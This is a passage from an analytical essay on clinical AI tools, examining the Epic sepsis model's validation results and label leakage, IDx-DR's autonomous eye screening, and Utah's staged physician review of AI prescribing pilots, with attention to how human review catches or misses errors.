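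*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) notes that the 2021 study, the best-known test of the Epic model, left out hospital stays in which staff could have received a live alert. The 2021 study therefore compared the model with doctors working without it. It measured e, the chance that the tool errs, but not m, the chance that a reviewer misses the error.

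### If each alert had ordered antibiotics

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how much difference the doctors' judgment made. If the hospital had connected the software to the pharmacy so that every alert started broad-spectrum antibiotics without anyone's approval, up to 6,128 people without sepsis would have received them. Some were probably already taking antibiotics for other infections, and a few may have benefited.

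Shappell and colleagues found a 17.3% rate of possible drug complications. At that rate, the false alerts would have led to about 1,060 complications, though some of these patients would have had the same problems anyway.

The benefit would have gone to the 183 patients who were treated late. If automatic orders had brought their antibiotics forward by three hours, and each hour saved 6 lives per 1,000 patients, as in the New York data, about 3 more of them would have survived. Both estimates borrow rates from other groups of patients, and a death is far worse than most of the complications. Still, few hospitals would treat 6,128 people unnecessarily to save about three, particularly if just examining the flagged patients could save the same three.

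The missed cases would have added to the damage if doctors had come to rely on the automatic orders. About 1,025 patients whom the model never flagged still got timely antibiotics because a doctor noticed that they were ill. Those doctors would still have been on the ward if the software had been connected to the pharmacy, but they might have had less reason to look for sick patients themselves.

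### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study. It told Jercich (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) that the researchers had picked a low cut-off suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms and suit ordinary doctors and nurses better. Epic also argued that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that in real time it would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

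The point about the cut-off is correct, but a higher cut-off would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on any cut-off. Epic presented the 183 patients as people who might have benefited, while the researchers cited the same patients as evidence of failure because they were only 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

The dispute over definitions is harder to settle because sepsis has no decisive test, so a study has to decide which patients had it and when it began. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices differ between hospitals. More importantly, a model trained this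 way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team instead used a definition closer to those used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis and said the two sides defined onset differently.

When Epic revised the model, it adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company says that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". That may be true, although the definition appeared in 2016, two years before the model's release. Epic's explanation is also a weak answer to the 2021 study, which did not use Sepsis-3 either.

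Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the accuracy and warning time of a locally trained sepsis model varied considerably with the definition of sepsis they used. A hospital therefore can't compare two published AUROCs unless it knows how each study defined sepsis.

### Predictions that followed the doctors

Kamran and colleagues examined how much of the model's accuracy came from the period after clinicians had begun testing or treating the patient for sepsis, a question the earlier study had left open. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered blood cultures, a lactate measurement, antibiotics or fluids before the patient formally met the criteria.

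The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time with less of the record.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the only period in which an alert could have given a doctor new information. The AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The positive predictive value of 5% is about what picking patients at random would achieve, because 4.9% of all the patients developed sepsis.

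This problem is called label leakage, because information about the answer (the label) gets into the data that the model uses to predict it. Two routes are orders for antibiotics and orders for blood cultures. The model's predictions therefore depended partly on decisions by the clinicians who were supposed to check them. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

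Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Early in a stay, the record contains less data of every kind, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, so thin early data might account for more than half of the Epic model's decline. The rest is consistent with leakage. Whatever the cause, the alert was least informative when a doctor had not yet thought of sepsis.

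Leakage affects coupling because it makes the model's score depend on what clinicians have already ordered. An alert about a patient whom a doctor is already treating does little good, but it also does little harm, because the doctor knows the patient. The risk is to the patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, who gets a low score because nobody has ordered anything. A nurse who takes that score as a second opinion is seeing the clinicians' original judgment again.

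Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports Epic's reply that organisations with different ways of working had seen benefits. Results from one hospital can't refute that. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Michigan's main hospital treats many patients with these conditions.

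### Results with live alerts

Studies from other hospitals also found that alerts tended to arrive late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston in 2023, when the alerts were live. A pop-up alert appeared when clinicians opened the chart of a patient who scored at least 6. Within a six-hour window, alerts identified 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. Over the whole hospital stay, the figures were about 41% and 31%. But half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

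Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes a smaller emergency department study in which doctors typically ordered antibiotics five minutes before the score reached 6. Only 21 patients in that study had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. Raising the cut-off makes the timing worse, because the score takes longer to reach it. EHRIntelligence's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* reports that clinicians acted a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher cut-offs. This is another problem with Epic's advice to use a higher cut-off for doctors and nurses.

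The only randomised trial of the first version, however, found a benefit. It is the trial mentioned earlier, in which a flag in the record and a message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes how MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran the trial in its emergency department from August to December 2019. The software calculated a score for every patient, but staff saw alerts only for the 285 patients in one group, while alerts for the 313 in the other group were recorded silently. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

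Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, said that a validation study measures how well the model performs, while his trial tested whether physicians do better with it. Both results can therefore be right. An alert with poor accuracy may still help if it leads a pharmacist to call a busy doctor about a patient who is waiting for antibiotics. Pharmacists were the group that liked the system most.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it didn't measure the effect of either alone. Barey told Siwicki that the trial ended early because the workflow was so effective, but trials stopped early for good results tend to overstate the benefit. The trial also took place in one emergency department, where staff see every patient within hours of arrival, and nobody has repeated it on a ward at night.

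### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones' errors. Unlike the old weighted sum, the new model can learn that a reading matters only in combination with another. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

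Wong and colleagues tested the later version of the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it to local data. Singh and Tarabichi, who had reached very different results with the first version, both took part. To compare the sites, the researchers set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
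|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

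The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The second version also kept most of its accuracy on predictions made before clinicians acted, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, so it depends much less on doctors' orders than the first did.

The differences between sites matter for anyone who wants to install the model. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The cut-offs varied even more, and if Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14. The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department and worse at the two sites that were single large referral hospitals. This fits earlier evidence that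 sepsis acquired in hospital is harder to predict.

The warning times are longer than the first version's, but they are medians for only the cases the model caught. At Emory, a quarter of the correct alerts came less than 42 minutes before the patient met the criteria. In the earlier example of a missed case, staff needed 60 minutes after the nurse noticed a problem to get a doctor to the bedside and give the first dose.

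Some patients never had a usable score. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the laboratory has not yet reported a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as cases without a warning lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Many of them were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without the software, but a hospital that plans around the 60% figure will overestimate how many cases the model catches.

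The way the study identified sepsis created a subtler problem. Under its version of Sepsis-3, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody recognised or treated would therefore count as not having sepsis, and a low score for that patient would count as correct. The study could also wrongly count patients as having sepsis. The alerts were live, so one might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help the patient qualify as a sepsis case and make the alert look right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which suggests that the second effect was small.

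### Patients or predictions

In all these studies, the AUROC mostly depends on one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began, but nurses and doctors see a stream of alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation by patient with evaluation by prediction on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The second version of the model was running there without local tuning and without showing its alerts to staff, so the alerts could not have changed treatment.

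| Method | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Every prediction, judged over the next eight hours | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The first method overstates the model's accuracy in two ways. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm.

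Wong and colleagues also judged individual predictions and got better results than Tuttle and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a twelve-hour period. Local tuning is one likely reason. Another may be that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and then averaged them. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, so a model that simply gives higher scores to new arrivals will look better when a study pools all the hours.

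Both teams considered muting repeated alerts, the usual remedy for alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduced the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Muting protects one buffer, the nurse's attention, but can use up another, the time available to treat the patient. If a patient sets off a false alarm at nine in the morning and begins to develop sepsis at noon, the nurse will have found nothing wrong at nine and will get no second alert until five in the afternoon.

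### Sepsis systems judged by outcomes

Studies of a few sepsis systems have followed patients' outcomes. One of these systems, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study in which TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Fewer of them died when a clinician confirmed the alert promptly.

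This comes closer than an AUROC to measuring benefit, but it compares fast responses with slow ones, and patients were not assigned to either. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival. The analysis also leaves out patients with false alerts, who would bear most of the harm from overtreatment.

COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, can decline to give a score when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. Few other sepsis tools have this safeguard. Researchers there compared sepsis patients in two emergency departments before and after COMPOSER's introduction and found fewer deaths afterwards. A before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, such as staffing or the pressures of the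 pandemic.

Randomised evidence is scarcer and shows smaller effects. A trial in a Thai hospital, described in the same review, tested alerts from a model with an AUROC of 0.93. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The much-criticised Epic model saved 42 minutes at MetroHealth. The Thai hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, so the alerts had little time to save. A tool's benefit depends on how well people perform without it, which AUROC does not measure.

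Wong and colleagues note that reported accuracy has generally been better for TREWS and COMPOSER than for Epic's second version. The developers of TREWS and COMPOSER also had them tested as part of a workflow in which someone was expected to respond. It isn't clear how much of the better outcomes came from the models and how much from the response.

### Absorbed or unnoticed

One reading of the Epic case is that loose coupling worked. The first version of the model was wrong most of the time. An insulin pump with the same error rate would have put people in danger on its first night, but clinicians carried on treating sepsis without the model. They acted before patients met the formal criteria in 85% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and before the alert in many of Houston's. They gave timely antibiotics to most of the patients the model would have missed. According to STAT's *In the battle of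 sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off.

The other reading is that this slack kept the model in use for so long. Epic released it in 2018, the first independent validation came out in 2021, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used it. By then 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, had moved to the second version. When nurses dismiss a false alert, nothing happens that anyone would investigate. If the software misses a case, staff see no alert, and if the patient dies, sepsis is enough to explain the death. Perrow's remark that loose coupling muffles warnings was about a memo that sat inside a company after the valve failure at Davis-Besse. Hospitals often had no such warning about the sepsis model, because they commonly install these tools without testing them on their own patients.

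Some of the organisations that kept the first version may have had good reasons. Its AUROC reached 0.84 at one of the four sites in the 2026 study, and a hospital with MetroHealth's arrangements might reasonably want to keep what MetroHealth had. But a hospital can know whether either reason applies to it only if it has checked.

The second reading explains more of the record. Clinicians clearly absorbed many of the errors, but there is almost no evidence that they did so without harm. If each of the 6,128 false alerts in the Michigan data had taken ten minutes to assess, the total would have been about 1,020 hours, or a little over three hours of staff time a day, taken from other patients. In MedCity News (2021), a clinician described two or three sepsis warnings a day and the distress they caused among nurses. Some false alerts presumably also led to antibiotics. Michigan Medicine's *Antibiotic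 use and sepsis make recent improvements* describes research that eased fears that faster sepsis treatment would drive up antibiotic use, but that research covers hospitals' treatment of sepsis in general and can't show what this model's alerts did.

Validation studies compare a score with a diagnosis. They do not measure what clinicians then decide to do or whether patients are harmed. Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess outcomes, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to do so. A tool's AUROC is therefore not evidence of whether it harmed or helped patients.

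To find out, a hospital would have to show alerts for some patients and silence them for others, as MetroHealth did, and then follow everyone the software scored, including those without sepsis. But a single hospital would have too few patients to tell whether the model caused or prevented one death for every hundred patients with sepsis. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the 2026 study died in hospital, and a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9% would need roughly 27,000 sepsis patients, half in each group. The four health systems in that study had 7,401 between them.

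## What changes when the clinician is removed?

Clinicians could ignore the Epic model because they were already looking after the patients it scored. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. It is used in family doctors' offices, where staff can't read the photographs themselves and act on the result without an eye specialist looking at them first. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic system in any field of medicine to receive FDA authorisation.

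Removing the reviewer sets m to 1 in the e × m × r model, but for IDx-DR this holds only for missed cases, not for false alarms.

### How IDx-DR works

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics published, limits the software to adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Their vision should be stable and free of symptoms. Clinics may use the software only with the Topcon NW400 camera.

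In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), an operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The first algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view in seconds. If the images fail, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and can try three more times.

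The second algorithm has separate detectors for the usual signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another program combines their findings into one of two results. If the result is "more than mild" retinopathy, staff refer the patient to an eye specialist. This category includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can damage sight. If the result is negative, the usual advice is to screen again in 12 months.

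Some patients get no result even after the eye drops. Under the FDA's instructions, staff should send them to a specialist, because a cataract or serious retinopathy may be the cause. The software can therefore fail safely, as long as nobody treats "no result" as a sign of healthy eyes.

IDx-DR is probably easier to understand than a sepsis score, because each of its separate detectors looks for something an eye specialist would also look for. But the family doctor usually can't judge the photographs. The doctor can make sure a patient with a positive result gets a referral, but has no independent way to question a negative result.

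### The 2018 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017. The operators, who had never photographed an eye before, received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients' eyes and scanned their retinas to measure thickness. Expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results.

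The readers could grade 852 people, and the software gave a usable result for 819 of them, or 96.1%.

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected it | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software did not detect it | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The published sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%. The FDA's summary leads with 87.4% and 89.5%, which come straight from the table. The specificities differ because partway through, to find enough people with retinopathy, the researchers began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. Such patients may more often have mild damage, which the software can mistake for something worse, so the researchers adjusted the specificity to estimate what it would have been without this recruitment. The sensitivities differ because of a standard correction for small samples, which has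 the same effect as adding half a patient to the detected cases and half to the missed ones. This changes 173 ÷ 198 (87.4%) to 173.5 ÷ 199 (87.2%).

The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 81.8% to 91.2%. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. To limit its influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end.

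Most of the missed disease was relatively mild. The software detected every patient whose retinopathy was worse than the lowest grade that calls for referral, including all 16 with the most advanced form, in which fragile new vessels grow. It did less well on macular oedema, missing three of the 19 people whose thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula. An expert might have done no better from photographs, since the readers in Wisconsin recognised only 6 of the 19 when using them.

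### Results outside the trial

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) points out that many studies of eye-screening software use high-quality images and so overlook patients whose images are poor or missing. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) counted those patients in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. Of the 875 people they tested at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021, only 63.4% received a result. Staff could not get a full set of images from 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%.

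The German protocol did not allow eye drops, or new photographs after the software had rejected the first set, and 63.4% of patients got a result. In the American trial, 64.7% of participants got a result on the first attempt and 96.1% did in the end. Retakes and drops may therefore explain most of the gap between the two studies, though the patients also differed. A busy clinic that skips those steps to save time could lose about a third of its results.

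The patients without a full set of images were often the ones who most needed an examination. Of the 63 people with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% lacked one. Cataracts and small pupils also caused failures. If these patients go to a specialist, as the FDA's instructions require, the software's failure does them little harm.

Among patients who got a result, the software rated the disease as milder than an eye specialist did in 4.8% of cases and as more severe in 41.0%. Some of these overestimates would not have led to a needless referral, because the European version reports four grades, and a patient with no disease who is rated as having mild disease would still be told to come back in a year.

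*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025), a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, reports that in a Dutch study, IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91% by one grading scale and 68% by another. For disease that threatened sight, it was about 62% to 64%, compared with 97.4% in the American trial. As with the sepsis studies, this difference may come partly from how each study defined and graded the disease. It is still too large for a clinic to assume that the software will catch nearly all severe cases wherever it is used.

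### Ten thousand patients

Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes take the test, 20% of them have more than mild disease, and the software performs as well as it did in the 2018 trial. For simplicity, everyone gets a usable result.

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 1,744 | 744 | 2,488 |
| Told to return in 12 months | 256 | 7,256 | 7,512 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

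The 744 people whom the software refers needlessly lose some time and may worry, but a specialist examines their eyes a few weeks later, in another building, before anyone treats them. This review is better than most reviews of sepsis alerts because the specialist can examine the eye directly instead of rereading the software's data.

The 256 people with missed disease have no symptoms, and their doctor has a negative result, so no one has a reason to look again until the next screening. They make up about 1 in 29 of the people who test negative. IDx-DR is therefore loosely coupled for false alarms, but whether a missed case is caught in time depends almost entirely on how slowly the disease progresses and whether the patient returns.

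### Two misses in a row

If the software's errors on successive tests were independent, it would miss about 33 of the 2,000 diseased patients on both of two tests (0.128 × 0.128, or 1.6%). With a third test, it would miss about four on all three.

But the errors may not be independent. In a separate study in the FDA's summary, 24 people went through the whole procedure ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. For 23 of them, every usable result was the same. This consistency means that the result depends mostly on the patient's eye and very little on chance. If the software misreads a particular eye, it will probably misread a second set of photographs taken the same day. In the worst case, the second test would miss all 256 patients instead of 33.

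A year later, retinopathy may have worsened and become easier to see. In the trial, the software missed only cases at the lowest grade that required referral. Many of the patients it misses twice should therefore have disease that has barely advanced, and waiting is least risky for them. Macular oedema is a more worrying exception, because swelling that doesn't show in photographs can threaten sight without becoming much more likely to be found at the next test.

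All of this assumes that patients come back. Abràmoff and colleagues cite figures from 2008 in which fewer than half of Americans with diabetes kept to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If half of the 256 return after a year and the errors are independent, the second test finds about 112 of them. That leaves 144 undiagnosed, compared with 33 if everyone had returned. Getting patients to return can therefore matter more than raising sensitivity by a few percentage points. A family doctor's office has an advantage here, because people with diabetes already go there for other reasons.

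### The buffers that remain

With no clinician reviewing IDx-DR's results, the FDA relied on later exams to catch missed disease. Its summary says that retinopathy is understood to progress slowly, so repeat screenings give more chances to find it. The FDA also expects annual visits to an eye specialist to catch the disease in some missed patients, but this safeguard is limited because IDx-DR exists largely for people who don't make those visits.

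The narrow indication protects patients by excluding those whom a missed diagnosis would harm soonest. The trial excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone already diagnosed with severe retinopathy. These people need a specialist straight away, and after a false negative they could lose their sight before the next test. The limit works only if staff ask about symptoms before they take the photographs. A receptionist who books every patient with diabetes for a scan without asking about symptoms removes this buffer and may never notice.

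Specialist follow-up protects only the patients who attend, and in a Tanzanian study of AI-supported screening, most of those who needed a referral did not. The study included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that 35.9% of the patients who needed a referral saw a specialist within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, about twice the 18.2% who did after standard screening.

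At the higher Tanzanian rate, only 626 of the 1,744 patients the software correctly referred in the example would see a specialist within eight weeks. The other 1,118 outnumber the 256 patients the software missed by more than four to one. American patients may attend more reliably, but a clinic that measures only the software's accuracy could overlook the largest source of harm.

Removing the specialist also removes the chance that an eye doctor looking for retinopathy will notice something else. In the 2018 trial, IDx-DR did not flag six people who had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six would have had glaucoma. Another 13 unflagged people had deposits or thinning that can accompany macular degeneration. IDx-DR was not meant to detect either disease, and the FDA's warnings state this. But a patient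 who is told "the eye test was fine" may not know that the test didn't cover these conditions.

### The realistic alternative

A careful eye specialist with a thickness scanner would probably find more disease than IDx-DR, but many patients never see a specialist. Suppose specialists examine half of the 10,000 people and make no mistakes. They would find 1,000 of the 2,000 cases, while IDx-DR would find 1,744 if everyone took the test. IDx-DR would find as many cases as the specialists if it tested about 57% of the people.

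Specialists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye with a lens and a light detected 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. Those studies may not reflect current practice, and the company had a reason to cite them. Even so, they make it hard to argue that an untested human examination is automatically safer.

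If someone who already sees a specialist every year switches to IDx-DR because it is quicker, they lose the check for glaucoma and perhaps the thickness scan, and gain only convenience. The software can therefore make them less safe, even though it can make other patients safer.

Better detection should save sight, but few studies have measured whether it does. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most of the evidence on AI eye screening concerns accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

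### Other autonomous readers

Two other American systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, also screen for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, a review of AI in retinal imaging, gives their trial results, applied below to the same 10,000 patients.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | Referred needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
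| IDx-DR | 87.2% | 90.7% | 256 | 744 |
| EyeArt | 96% | 88% | 80 | 960 |
| AEYE-DS | 92–93% | 89–94% | 140–160 | 480–880 |

In the table, EyeArt would miss 176 fewer people than IDx-DR and needlessly refer 216 more. The trials had different patients, so this doesn't prove that EyeArt is better. But specialists catch false referrals, while missed cases go unnoticed until the next test, so most clinics with enough specialists should accept the extra referrals in order to miss fewer cases.

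AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) reports usable results for 99% of patients with a single image of each eye. This makes the test faster, and fewer people need drops or retakes. However, one photograph may show less of the retina than two, and the software passes fewer undecided cases to a specialist because it gives more patients a result.

Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays has the same asymmetry but fewer buffers. The software signs off the images it rates as clearly normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. If it leaves a normal image in the queue by mistake, the radiologist loses a minute. But every image it wrongly signs off is a missed case, such as a small tumour, because no radiologist checks the image.

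Some conditions visible on a chest X-ray, such as a collapsed lung, also leave very little time to correct a miss. Patients don't usually have another X-ray booked for next year either. Most people have a chest X-ray because of a symptom, and they may come back if it persists. But a normal report could persuade them or their doctor to wait longer. A hospital could restore some of the slack by limiting the software to outpatients and telling them when to return if they still feel ill.

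Skin-lesion triage is closer to eye screening. Software examines a photograph of a mole, clears it if it looks harmless and otherwise sends the patient to a dermatologist, who can take a biopsy before removing more tissue. A missed melanoma may have months to spread. Patients can watch a mole but not their own retina, so clear advice to return if the mole changes is a useful buffer. But the software assesses only the mole in the photograph, while a dermatologist who examines the rest of the patient's skin may find a more dangerous one.

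### Utah's prescribing pilots

With all these systems, a false alarm leads to another test. In Utah's newest pilots, the software's decision can lead directly to treatment. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant licensing agency can temporarily waive a state rule for one product. The first agreements covered prescription renewals. In October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which software can also issue first prescriptions for acne.

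ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a process in which an adult answers questions on a phone and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Physicians check these prescriptions in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Check by physicians |
|---|---|---|
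| 1 | First 100 | Approval of every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Review of every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | Review of a sample afterwards |

Accounts differ on how often reviews take place in the later stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes weekly reviews, followed by monthly samples of at least 10%. ABC News gives the same intervals as the Utah office.

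In stage 1, the physician approves each prescription in advance and can protect that patient from a mistake. In stage 2, the physician reads the case a week later and can tell the patient to stop using the cream, which will usually be soon enough for a skin irritation. In stage 3, no physician reviews most patients' cases unless the patient reports a side effect or the software refers them to a physician. Reviewing a sample of cases mainly protects future patients, by revealing faults that the company can fix.

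Small samples often miss rare faults. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five of them are wrong. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including any of the five. Weekly sampling would find a common fault sooner, but it would be no more likely to find a rare one if physicians read the same number of cases in total.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first two are weaker evidence than they appear. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if none of 500 does, about 0.6%. Automation bias may also inflate the agreement rate if physicians see the software's choice before making their own. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but not how often they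 would have chosen the same treatment without seeing the recommendation.

This evidence may be enough for acne creams, though the same three stages would be much less reassuring for a blood thinner. The acne software can choose only from approved creams and gels, and must turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. It can't prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Patients can message a physician at any time. The worst likely outcome is sore skin or a few more weeks of acne, so a patient can usually recover from an unreviewed mistake.

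Utah's renewal pilots start from a decision a doctor has already made. Software from Doctronic, the first company to take part, can renew an existing prescription but can't change the dose or start a new drug. A pharmacist sees each renewal and can send it to a physician. These limits and checks are buffers, but a drug that was right last year may be wrong now if the patient's kidney function has declined.

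In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, Utah's medical licensing board complains that medical professionals had not properly reviewed the proposal before it began, and asks the state to suspend the pilot. The state stressed in its reply, Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician was still approving every renewal. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Because a physician was approving every renewal, that record is only weak evidence of how safe the software would be alone.

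The state has since tightened the rule on when Doctronic can apply to drop the advance approvals. Originally it could apply after 250 prescriptions in total, so a long run of easy renewals could have led to dropping the approvals for riskier drugs too. Now each group of medications needs its own 250. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. Both changes follow the office's publicly stated principle of requiring more evidence where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

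### Who is liable

When a radiologist uses software and misses a tumour, the patient can usually complain about the radiologist. With IDx-DR, no clinician reads the images. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), a review of how AI changes the relationship between doctors and patients, reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of clinicians, and calls the arrangement exceptional. The arrangement makes sense because the family doctor cannot check the reading and the company can improve the software.

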